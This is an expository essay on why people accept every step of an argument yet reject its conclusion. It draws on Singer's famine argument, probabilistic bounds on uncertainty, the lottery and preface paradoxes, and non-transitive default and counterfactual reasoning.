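# Intransitivity of Human Judgement: Why Sound Steps Can Fail to Add Up to a Consistent Whole

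## Accepting every step and rejecting the conclusion

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, unlike "is a friend of". People often take transitivity for granted in their beliefs and preferences. Someone who works through a forty-line proof expects to believe the last line, and someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should, it seems, prefer tea to water. Yet people often agree to each step of an argument and still reject its conclusion, and they often make choices between pairs of things that fit no single ranking. Philosophers, psychologists and economists who study these failures disagree about which of them are mistakes.

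The moral philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, built an argument that many readers grant piece by piece and then refuse. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. In its more modest version it runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
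2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to famine relief.
4. Some of what they would otherwise buy with that money, such as new clothes to look well dressed, has no moral significance.
5. So they ought to give that money away, and they do wrong if they keep it.

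The argument depends mostly on its second line. Singer supported it with the case of a person who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning, and ought to wade in even though this will muddy some clothes. Hardly anyone objects to that. But the principle makes no exception for distance, or for the presence of millions of other people who could help just as well. If it applies at the pond, it also applies to Bengal, and giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of charity that is good to do but not wrong to omit. Singer preferred a stronger principle, that people must keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. That would bring them very near to the refugees' material circumstances. He offered the modest version to show that even a premise he thought undeniable would require a great change in how people live.

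He also foresaw a reader who can find no faulty line and still feels sure that something must be wrong somewhere.

### Why valid steps compose

A step of reasoning is locally valid if it leads from truths only to truths, whatever the final conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who urges people to judge steps separately from conclusions, illustrates this with algebra in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*. The step from x = y to 2x = 2y is locally valid because no values make the first equation true and the second false. The step from xy = xz to y = z works when x is 2 and y and z are both 3, but it is not locally valid. When x is 0, y is 4 and z is 17, the first equation becomes 0 = 0 and the second becomes 4 = 17.

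Invalid steps can be hard to spot when the conclusion is welcome. Singer discussed this argument: if everyone in my circumstances gave £5 to the relief fund, there would be enough for the refugees; I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances; therefore I have no obligation to give more than £5. He accepted both premises but rejected the step to the conclusion, because it drops the first premise's condition that everyone gives. The premises show only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and in fact not everyone does.

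The five numbered lines contain no such gap. Premises entail a conclusion, in the classical sense, when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Entailment of this kind is transitive. Suppose A entails B and B entails C. Then B is true in every situation where A is true, and C is true in every situation where B is true, so A entails C. The same reasoning applies to each added step, including steps that introduce new premises, so an argument made of valid steps is valid however long it is.

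A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. Anyone who accepts lines 1 to 4 and denies line 5 therefore holds inconsistent beliefs, provided that the words keep their meanings, however long the argument or odd its conclusion. Valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion, no matter how many are combined. When the premises and steps seem acceptable but the conclusion does not, the cause must be something other than combining valid steps.

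The problem may lie in the premises. Readers are seldom certain of them, and slight doubts about each can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Or the steps may hold only most of the time. For example, donations usually reach people in need, but rules that usually hold can't be chained together as valid steps can.

A phrase may also change its meaning between lines, and "morally significant" is an obvious candidate. Singer deliberately let readers supply their own account of it. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that a person could, without obvious irrationality, count fashionable dress as morally significant. A reader might take the phrase at line 2 to cover anything of the slightest moral weight, so that even minor concerns excuse people from helping, and at line 4 to cover only grave matters, which exclude new clothes. Both lines are then easy to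 accept, but they can no longer be combined because the phrase means something different in each.

When the steps are comparisons, people may change the standard from one comparison to the next. For example, they may judge by what is at stake when they rank a stranger's life above a new coat, but by what their neighbours expect of them when they rank the coat above a donation that would save the stranger.

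Finally, a mind may never bring its beliefs together at all. Singer remarked that people who spend money on new clothes or a new car feel no shame about it, and that the alternative does not even occur to them. They apply one principle beside ponds and another in shops. (One conjecture is that evolution only ever demanded local validity, so that nothing forced the two to meet.)

### Parts that fit in pairs

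A puzzle with three points and two colours illustrates that last possibility exactly. Call the points A, B and C, and require every two of them to differ in colour. Any two of these three requirements can be met together. For example, colouring A red, B blue and C red satisfies the requirement on A and B and the requirement on B and C. But no colouring meets all three, because A and C must both differ from B, and with only two colours they must then match each other. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), a paper about claims that software collects from many documents, proves the general version. With N points and N − 1 colours, there are N(N − 1)/2 requirements, and any two can be met together, but no colouring meets them all.

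Entailment still holds here. The requirements on A–B and B–C together entail that A and C match, which contradicts the requirement on A–C. Anyone who draws that inference sees the contradiction immediately, but comparing the requirements only two at a time will never reveal it.

The conflict depends on the ring being closed. Without the requirement on A and C, the points form an open chain, and alternating the colours satisfies a chain of any length. In *Contextuality* (2020), the logician Samson Abramsky compares such cases to the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangular frame in which each corner makes sense as a joint between solid beams, although no solid object could have all three. He also notes that, by a theorem of Abraham Robinson's, two theories that do not contradict each other in their shared vocabulary can always be combined into one consistent theory. This fails for three theories,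 as the three-point puzzle shows. Agreement between pairs does suffice in some arrangements, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) credits Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis with characterising these for databases.

Checking beliefs in larger groups does not guarantee that they are all consistent. Abramsky describes a ring of statements in which each reads "the next statement is true", except for the last, which reads "the first statement is false". The full set is inconsistent, but removing any one statement makes the rest consistent. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that for any fixed number k, there is a family of requirements in which any k can hold together but the whole family cannot. Someone who tested their beliefs in groups of ten could therefore still hold eleven that are inconsistent.

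In Singer's argument, the four premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but any four of these five claims can be true together. If starvation were not very bad, for instance, the principle, the facts about relief funds and the triviality of new clothes would create no duty to give. This may be partly why rejecting the conclusion feels so comfortable, since a reader who compares any two of the claims will find them consistent.

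### What follows and what to believe

Removing any one of the five claims restores consistency, and logic does not determine which one should go. The reader has these options:

- Drop a premise. Arthur held that people may give greater weight to their own interests and purposes simply because they are their own, which is a reason to reject the principle in line 2.
- Reject a step, by showing that the conclusion does not follow, as Singer did with the £5 argument. Against the numbered version this works only if some term shifts its meaning.
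- Accept the conclusion. This was Singer's choice. He thought the clash a criticism of ordinary standards of behaviour and not of his argument.
- Lower confidence. The reader takes the strangeness of the conclusion as evidence that some premise is false, cannot tell which, and believes each of them a little less. Singer tried to weaken that evidence by quoting Thomas Aquinas, for whom whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor. The conclusion would have seemed less strange in other times and places.
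- Remain inconsistent, keeping all five claims and getting on with life.

Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that the last option need not be a lapse of reason, though it looks like one. His argument rests on a distinction between implication, which is a relation among propositions, and inference, which is a change in what somebody believes. Modus ponens is a rule about implication, by which p and "if p then q" together imply q. It does not follow that a person who believes the first two should come to believe q. Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that this person may already believe q is false, and should then stop believing either p or the conditional. A valid argument establishes that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, but deciding which belief to give up depends on everything else the person believes.

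Harman's distinction also bears on closure. Beliefs are closed under a rule if the believer also believes everything the rule yields from them. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless, and Harman thought it irrational to clutter a finite memory with them. He allowed that people believe a great deal implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, without having to store it. But a person's explicit beliefs will never be closed under entailment, and neither will those of any other bounded agent, meaning an agent with limited memory, time and computing power. In *Change in View* (2012), a reprinted excerpt from his 1986 book, Harman says only that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply something "can be a reason to believe" it, and other reasons can outweigh that one.

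Harman thought that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. People who discover a contradiction in their beliefs may see no easy repair and may lack the time or ability to find the best one. At least sometimes, they should then put up with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated. Harman thought most ordinary people should respond to many paradoxical arguments this way. If they tried to remove every threat of inconsistency, they might have to give up too many beliefs that they have no other reason to abandon. Work by He and colleagues in computer science lends this some support. They show that finding the smallest set of claims to delete is, in the worst case, NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the sets grow. They also warn that consistent claims can still be false, and that a repair may delete a correct minority report.

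This excuses Singer's reader less than it may seem to. Harman's permission depends on isolating the contradiction, which is easy when it concerns, say, the sentence "This sentence is false", because the answer has little effect on ordinary life. The conflict over famine relief is harder to isolate because it comes up every time the reader has money to spare. The reader also can't use lack of time as an excuse for decades.

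In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", published in *Mind* in 1895, the Tortoise accepts two propositions from Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this too, and still does not accept Z. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, with several million to come. According to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction of the same title,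 nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic.

Philosophers usually conclude from the Tortoise's refusal that a rule of inference is not another premise, and that logic must therefore consist of rules as well as truths. Harman accepted only the first claim. The Tortoise could also accept the rule "from A and B, infer Z" and still not infer Z. He lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, which people need for every sort of reasoning, about chemistry as much as about triangles.

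Singer's reader differs from the Tortoise, who has no objection to Z but still does not accept it. The reader who rejects line 5 usually believes something that conflicts with it, for instance that nobody does wrong by buying a coat. Adding premises of the form "if all this is true, then that must be true" will not persuade either of them, but an opponent can question the reader's contrary belief, and the reader can defend it.

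### Entailment, evidence and preference

In both refusals, the person fails to accept what follows from premises they believe. The relation between those premises and the conclusion is still transitive. Writers often confuse this failure with two other things called intransitivity.

Evidential support is not transitive. If somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack, learning that it is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades, and learning that it is the ace of spades makes it certain that it is an ace. Yet learning that it is black does not change the probability that it is an ace, which remains one in thirteen. A person can therefore accept both steps and correctly reject the conclusion that being black makes the card more likely to be an ace.

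With preferences, the dispute is about whether rationality always requires transitivity. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle, and her preferences are incoherent in the sense that no single ordering fits them all. Standard theories of rational choice treat transitivity as an axiom, so they count the cycle as irrational, but *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that transitivity binds a rational person only in some cases. Nobody could make the same case about classical entailment, whose transitivity follows from its definition. A preference cycle is also not a contradiction, because one person can have all three preferences at the same time, whereas Singer's four premises and the denial of his conclusion cannot all be true.

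## Small doubts that add up along a chain of reasoning

Valid steps never lead from truths to a falsehood, but people are seldom certain that their premises are true. A reader may think each of Singer's four premises very likely and still wonder how confident to be in the conclusion. Probability theory sets an exact lower limit on that confidence.

### How much doubt a valid argument can pass on

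Edgington (1995) explains the limit through a story in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. John, a student, reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He meets Bright hurrying off to an appointment elsewhere, infers that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. His friend Mary points out that the notice may be wrong and that Bright may have lied, so John's conclusion can be wrong in more ways than either of his premises. Jane, who is writing a thesis on probability, replies with a theorem whose importance the philosopher Ernest Adams first recognised in the 1960s.

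Call the uncertainty of a claim one minus its probability. Adams's bound is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

u(C) ≤ u(A1) + u(A2) + … + u(An)

The proof starts with a single premise. If A entails C, then C is true in every possibility where A is true, so C is at least as probable as A. An argument with several premises reduces to this case, because one can join the premises into a single claim with "and". To find the lowest probability the joined claim can have, Jane takes a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, the probabilities of A and B. The lengths add up to 1.7, so if both matches lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents the probability that A and B are both true. The joined claim's uncertainty is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the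 premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. The same step works for each further premise. If John gives each of his two premises a probability of 0.99, he must give his conclusion at least 0.98.

The guarantee weakens quickly as premises are added. Ten premises, each with probability 0.95, guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 0.5, and twenty guarantee nothing. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* shows that no stronger guarantee is possible for arguments that need all their premises. The worst case is when no two premises are ever false together, because the ten 0.05 chances of error then add up to 0.5. If the ten premises are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 0.95. The conclusion may be more probable still, since it can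 be true even when a premise is false, as when Dullard turns up to lecture although the notice was a mistake.

Someone who gives each of Singer's four premises a probability of 0.9 must therefore give his conclusion at least 0.6. Doubts of that size justify some hesitation, but they do not justify thinking the conclusion false. The bound also works backwards. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that the conclusion is false must have doubts about the four premises that sum to at least 0.9, and so must put at least one premise at 0.775 or lower. (Whether an improbable conclusion is a good reason to doubt a premise is a separate question.)

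The bound holds only where the conclusion follows from the premises. In an example of Edgington's, someone thinks it 90 per cent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80 per cent likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. "Higher than" is transitive, so this person must think it at least 70 per cent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three are playing tennis, the same confidence that Mary will beat John and that John will beat Sue places no limit on the chance that Mary will beat Sue. Conditionals can fail in the same way, since "if A then B" and "if B then C" can both be very probable when "if A then C" is not.

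Many arguments lose less certainty than the sum of their premises' uncertainties suggests, because they don't need every premise to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The uncertainties sum to 20, so the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guaranteed minimum probability. But the claim that more than 900 are Democrats is false only if at least 100 reports are wrong. Since the average number of wrong reports is 20, this can happen at most a fifth of the time. The claim's probability is therefore at least 0.8, and it is very close to 1 if the errors are independent.

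Redundancy helps less when the claim is that several things are all equal. Suppose nine comparisons link ten objects in a chain, and each shows with probability 0.99 that its two objects are equal. Then all ten are equal with probability at least 0.91. Comparing all 45 pairs, with the same confidence in each, raises this lower bound only to 0.95. One odd object would make nine of the 45 comparisons wrong at once, so their errors need not be independent.

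### Whether people respect the bound

Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, tested the bound on short arguments. They asked 46 students in Saskatchewan how confident they were in 48 conditionals, in the two halves of each conditional, and in the negations of those halves. One conditional linked wider use of sunscreen to a fall in skin cancer. Half the students rated the statements separately, in random order. The others saw them as arguments, with the premises under "given" and the conclusion under "therefore". Because the students supplied their own probabilities for the premises, the researchers could calculate the lowest probability each student could give each conclusion without breaking the bound.

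On the 24 more believable conditionals, students who saw the arguments stayed within the bound 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the others. But random answers would have stayed within it nearly four times in five, because almost any confidence in the conclusion is acceptable when people have only moderate confidence in the premises. The students who saw the arguments beat chance by 9 percentage points, and the others by 2.5.

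The results also varied with the form of the argument. Students who saw the arguments beat chance on modus ponens but not on modus tollens, which goes from "if p then q" and not-q to not-p and is equally valid. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* (Singmann, Klauer and Over, 2014) had reported the same difference. The students in Saskatchewan did as well on the invalid argument from "if p then q" and q to p, where they had no need to stay within the bound. Evans and colleagues suggest that the students read the causal conditionals as running in both directions. The students also gave events an average probability of 0.52 and their negations 0.39, although the two should add up to 1.

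*Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, one with 871 people online and one with 48 students in France. For nearly every form of argument tested, participants' probabilities were coherent more often than expected by chance, and presenting the statements as arguments made no difference. The exception was an argument with one premise, where coherence requires only that the conclusion be at least as probable as the premise. The students read about Linda, whose description suits a feminist much better than a banker. They tended to give "Linda is a banker" a lower probability than "Linda is a feminist and a banker", even when they were inferring the first statement from the second.

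People therefore have some grasp of how doubt passes from premises to conclusion, but a vivid description can override it even in the simplest case. No argument in either study had more than two premises. Whether people lower their confidence by the right amount when an argument has ten or forty premises is still an open question.

### Believing each claim but not all of them

Outside experiments, people usually believe a claim or don't, without assigning it a probability. Threshold acceptance is a simple way to connect probability to belief. It counts a claim as believed when its probability exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.95.

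Beliefs of this kind are closed under steps from a single premise. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, so B passes the threshold whenever A does. If each line of a chain follows from the previous line alone, the conclusion passes whenever the first line does, however long the chain is. Closure can fail when an argument combines separate beliefs. Two independent claims at 0.96 both pass, but the probability that both are true is about 0.92, which is below the threshold.

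Henry Kyburg illustrated the failure in 1961 with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. By the 0.95 threshold, a person should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. A lottery with 21 tickets is enough to cause the problem at 0.95, and raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any level short of certainty there is a lottery large enough to cause the same problem.

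The preface paradox arises in ordinary scholarship, so it may look less like a trick than the lottery does. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in her book. Readers and reviewers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. She seems reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true.

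Makinson used no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The probability of at least one error is about 0.951, which just passes the 0.95 threshold. The author then believes all 300 claims and also that at least one is false. These 301 beliefs are inconsistent, although any 300 of them could be true together. Unlike the lottery player, she might be right about every claim, and the chance of that would be much higher if her claims tended to be true or false together.

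Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs may be rational even though the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she must change some of her beliefs to make the set rational, but he did not say which ones. She has no particular reason to withdraw any one claim in the book, and if she withdrew the preface, she would be ignoring good evidence about her own record.

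Kyburg replied that people need not join their beliefs. In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (Kyburg, 1992), he compares the lottery to measurement. Someone who takes many measurements should accept each result that is overwhelmingly probable, while being sure that in the long run some accepted result will be false. Richard Foley and David Christensen have also argued that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson later moved in this direction. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), he treats joining beliefs as a "lossy" rule and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

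This reply seems to permit too much. If nobody has to join their beliefs together, a reader can apparently believe all four of Singer's premises and reject his conclusion without making any mistake. The same would be true of any argument with more than one premise. Degrees of confidence limit what the reader can reject. Edgington observes that they explain why joining two nearly certain claims is almost harmless, while joining a thousand may be disastrous. A reader who is 90 per cent confident of each of Singer's premises must still be at least 60 per cent confident of his conclusion, whatever level of confidence she counts as belief. Christensen concludes more generally that logic constrains rational people mainly through their degrees of confidence, which should obey the rules of probability.

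Hannes Leitgeb keeps the joining rule but sets a stricter standard for belief. On his stability theory, all of a person's beliefs follow from one strongest belief, so they are consistent and include everything they jointly imply. That strongest belief must remain more probable than not, whatever the person might learn that is compatible with it. Consider a lottery player who believes that ticket 1 will lose but thinks that ticket 2 might win. She could learn, compatibly with her beliefs, that the winner is one of these two. That would reduce the probability of her strongest belief to a half, so the belief fails the test. She therefore can't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. But if she asks only whether her own ticket will win, and does not distinguish the others, she can believe that it will lose, even though her evidence is the same.

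The writer of the 300 independent claims fares worse under this test. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, she can't believe any of them, although each has a probability of 0.99. If she asks only how many errors the book contains, she can believe that there are at most six. Stability may suit someone who reasons from a few claims about one question, but over a long book it rules out beliefs that almost everybody would want to keep. Giving up unlimited joining seems the smaller sacrifice, provided that people keep track of how much doubt has built up.

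### Doubts about the steps

So far only the premises have been in doubt, but people also make mistakes in the steps. Suppose someone checks a forty-line proof and has a 0.99 chance of judging each line correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that every judgement is correct is about 0.67. By Adams's bound, it is at least 0.6 even if the errors are not independent. A mistaken step removes the proof's support for the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

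David Hume built a sceptical argument from this kind of doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 1, Part 4, Section 1). He argued that people can make mistakes in applying even the certain rules of mathematics. A mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he checks it, and more confident again when his friends approve. His confidence must therefore rest on probability, since certainty could not grow. Hume added that a careful reasoner who estimates his own reliability should then ask how reliable that estimate is, and so on without end. He thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing was left of it. People keep their beliefs anyway, which he took as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

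But the regress does not have to destroy belief. Doubts can go on forever and still have a small total. If they are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, each half the one before, they never sum to more than 0.1, and the belief keeps a probability of at least 0.9. Uncertainty about an estimate also does not always lower it. Someone who puts her reliability at 0.9, but thinks it could just as easily be 0.85 or 0.95, should still expect to be right nine times in ten. Hume's regress destroys belief only if every doubt lowers the probability and the doubts do not shrink fast enough. His example of the mathematician's friends also shows how independent checks can restore confidence that a single reading would not justify.

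### A preference cycle from unreliable links

Doubts about steps can weaken a conclusion, and they can also make choices run in a circle. DRMacIver, in an online notebook, describes an agent with this problem, caused by its unreliable arguments. The agent chooses between two claims at a time and gets a reward if the chosen claim is true. It knows how plausible each claim was to begin with, and it can ask how likely a valid proof is to lead from one to the other, but it cannot see the steps of the proof.

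Suppose three claims, A1, A2 and A3, have independent starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.01. One link runs from A1 to A2 and another from A2 to A3. Each link has an independent 0.04 chance of giving no information.

If the link from A1 to A2 is sound, A1 cannot be true while A2 is false. This rules out a case with probability 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 and leaves 0.802. In the remaining cases, A1 is true only when A2 is true, so the probability of A1 falls from 0.2 to 0.002/0.802, or about 0.0025. The probability of A2 rises slightly, from 0.01 to 0.01/0.802, or about 0.0125. After allowing for the 0.04 chance that the link is worthless, the agent gives A1 a probability of 0.96 × 0.0025 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.0104 and A2 a probability of 0.96 × 0.0125 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0124, so it chooses A2. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

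| What the agent considers | A1 | A2 | A3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.0104 | 0.0124 | – | A2 |
| A2 and A3 | – | 0.0005 | 0.0101 | A3 |
| A1 and A3 | 0.0180 | – | 0.0123 | A1 |
| All three, with both links in view | 0.0081 | 0.0006 | 0.0101 | A3 |

The agent prefers A2 to A1, A3 to A2, and A1 to A3. The route from A1 to A3 uses both links, so it fails if either is worthless, which has a probability of nearly 0.08. With these starting probabilities, the agent prefers A1 to a claim that A1 supposedly implies whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 0.05. The cycle appears when the chance of failure is below that level for one link but above it for two, which happens for any failure rate per link between about 0.025 and 0.05. At DRMacIver's own figure of 0.11, the agent prefers A1 to both other claims and there is no cycle, at least if the starting probabilities are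 independent. His printed formula also needs correcting so that each claim reverts to its own starting probability when a link fails.

The last row shows the agent's ranking when it considers both links at once. It weights four cases by their probabilities: both links are sound, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Each claim then has a single probability, so the three can always be ranked. The agent ranks A3 first, A1 second and A2 last, which reverses two of its three earlier choices. In the pairwise comparisons, it gave A2 a probability of 0.0124 beside A1 but only 0.0005 beside A3. A2 leads to the improbable A3, which counts heavily against A2, but the agent did not take this into account when it compared A2 with A1.

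DRMacIver concludes that even an ideal reasoner "will necessarily exhibit intransitive preferences" if parts of its reasoning are hidden from it and it does not know all the options in advance. "Necessarily" is too strong, since his example works only for a narrow range of failure rates. But the agent makes no error in any single comparison, given what it can see. He also argues that nobody could exploit the agent with a series of bets guaranteed to lose it money, because it would revise its probabilities as it chose. He does not prove this, and it holds only if the agent remembers what it learnt from earlier comparisons.

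## Steps that hold separately but do not chain

In a valid argument, each small doubt about a premise lowers the conclusion's guaranteed probability only slightly. In other chains of reasoning, two steps can both be nearly certain and still give the conclusion no guaranteed probability. For example, penguins are birds and birds usually fly, but penguins do not fly.

Suppose an island has 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly and 10 are penguins. Somebody picks an animal on the island. Let A be the claim that it is a penguin, B that it is a bird and C that it can fly, and write P(C|A) for the probability of C given A. Then P(B|A) is 1 and P(C|B) is 0.95, yet P(C|A) is 0. This is possible because 0.95 is an average over all the island's birds. Fifty of them cannot fly, and all ten penguins can be among those fifty.

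Chaining is safer when A makes up a large share of B. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, worked out how much safer. Let t be the probability of A given that at least one of A and B is true. The lowest possible value of P(C|A) is then

P(B|A) × P(C|B) − (1 − t) × (1 − P(C|B)) / t

or 0 if this is negative. On the island, t is the share of birds that are penguins, which is 0.01, and the formula guarantees nothing. If 200 of the 1,000 birds were penguins, t would be 0.2 and at least three quarters of the penguins would have to fly, because there are only 50 flightless birds to go round.

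If A is rare enough, the chain can fail even when both steps have probability 1. Imagine a dart that lands at random on a board, with every point equally likely. If it hits the exact centre, it hits the board. If it hits the board, it has probability 1 of missing the exact centre. But if it hits the exact centre, it has probability 0 of missing it. Gilio and colleagues note that if A is allowed to have probability zero, P(B|A) = 1 and P(C|B) = 1 are compatible with any value of P(C|A) from 0 to 1.

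The material conditional, which logicians use, does chain. It is true whenever A is false or C is true in "if A then C". Read this way, "if it is a penguin, it flies" is true of 990 of the island's birds because they aren't penguins. The statement therefore has a probability of 0.99 for a bird picked at random, but anyone who learns that the bird is a penguin should stop believing the statement.

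### Holding the earlier step fixed

A small change to the second step restores the guarantee. Instead of asking how probable C is given B, ask how probable it is given A and B together. C is true whenever B and C are both true, so P(C|A) is at least P(B and C|A). That in turn equals P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). Hence

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and two steps at 0.9 guarantee the conclusion 0.81. The corresponding rule of logic is cut: from "if A then B" and "if A and B then C", infer "if A then C". Cut does not lead anyone astray about penguins. The step it requires is "if it is a penguin and a bird, it usually flies", which nobody believes.

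Sometimes the ordinary figure for the second step, P(C|B), is enough. If A does not make C less probable among the cases where B is true, then P(C|A) is at least P(B|A) × P(C|B). Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, credits the philosopher Mary Hesse with a result to this effect. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events*, repair the chain another way, by adding the premise "if B then A". On the island, this would require most birds to be penguins.

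It also matters whether a person believes A or only supposes it. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) shows that chaining is safe when A is one of the premises. Someone who gives a probability of 0.95 to A, to B given A, and to C given B must give C at least 0.85. The penguin argument is not a counterexample, because a visitor who is nearly sure that the animal in front of her is a penguin can't also think it very likely to fly if it is a bird. She thinks that if it is a bird, it is almost certainly a penguin. Her belief in A has already lowered the probability she gives the second step, whereas someone who only supposes A may forget to lower it. In classical logic the difference doesn't arise, because whenever A and some premises together entail C, the premises alone entail "if A then C".

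### Why default reasoning gives up transitivity

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to automate everyday reasoning with default rules such as "birds normally fly". Further information can overturn a conclusion drawn from such a rule. Somebody who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If she then hears that Tweety is a penguin, she withdraws that conclusion but still believes that birds normally fly. By contrast, a valid argument stays valid when premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity.

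Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, asked which rules to keep when monotonicity is given up. They kept cut but dropped transitivity, because they proved that, given their other rules, transitivity and monotonicity imply each other.

A system that allows plain chaining is monotonic. All penguins are birds, so the rule "penguins are normally birds" holds trivially, and chaining it with "birds normally fly" gives "penguins normally fly". The same argument works for any narrower group, so more specific information could never overturn a general rule. Conversely, a monotonic system that has cut allows plain chaining. Monotonicity turns "if B, normally C" into "if A and B, normally C", and cut combines this with "if A, normally B" to give "if A, normally C". Plain chaining therefore amounts to cut plus the assumption that the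 second rule still holds once A is added, and that assumption is false for penguins.

Cut is safe because of what "normally" means in these systems. Kraus and colleagues imagine a reasoner who ranks situations by how normal they are, and who accepts "if A, normally B" when B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true. Those situations are then also among the most normal ones where A and B are both true. Anything that normally follows from A and B together is therefore true in them, so it normally follows from A alone. By contrast, the most normal birds include no penguins, so a rule about them need not hold for even the most normal penguin.

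To show how natural cut is, they imagine being told that it will probably rain tonight, and that if it rains, a horse called Fireball should win tomorrow's race. Most people would conclude that Fireball should win. They say that "there is no loss of confidence along the chain of derivations", which is true of their rankings but not of probabilities. If "normally" means "with a probability above 0.85", a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.9 chance of a win after rain both qualify, but the overall chance of a win may be only 0.81. They acknowledge that a fixed threshold breaks cut, and that Dov Gabbay had proposed a weaker rule. A reasoner who uses cut with probabilities can still calculate how much confidence to give up at each step, whereas plain chaining may leave no confidence in the conclusion at all.

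### Supposing what did not happen

Conditionals about what would have happened, or counterfactuals, fail to chain for a similar reason. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, gave an example about J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist director of the FBI:

- If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would now be a communist.
- If Hoover were now a communist, he would be a traitor.
- So if Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor.

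Both premises seem true and the conclusion seems false. Stalnaker's explanation starts from how people judge such claims. They add the "if" clause to their beliefs, adjust those beliefs to stay consistent, and see whether the main clause is then true. In his theory, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible world that differs least from the actual one while making A true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been.

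People have to find that world separately for each "if" clause. When they suppose that Hoover is a communist, they change his politics but keep his birthplace and job, so they imagine a communist who runs the FBI and is betraying his country. When they suppose that he was born a Russian, they also change his childhood, country and loyalties, so they imagine an ordinary Soviet citizen who is a communist but not a traitor.

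Cut blocks the argument by requiring a different second premise: if Hoover had been born a Russian and were now a communist, he would be a traitor. Nobody who accepts Stalnaker's first premise has a reason to accept this premise. Cut is valid in Stalnaker's theory. If B is true in the nearest world where A is true, then that world is also the nearest one where both are true, so by the second premise C is true in it.

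Stalnaker also gave a simpler case. A dry match would light if I struck it, but not if I had soaked it overnight first. If I had soaked and struck the match, I would have struck it, and if I had struck it, it would have lit. Chaining these steps gives the false conclusion that the soaked match would have lit, by the same pattern as the penguin argument.

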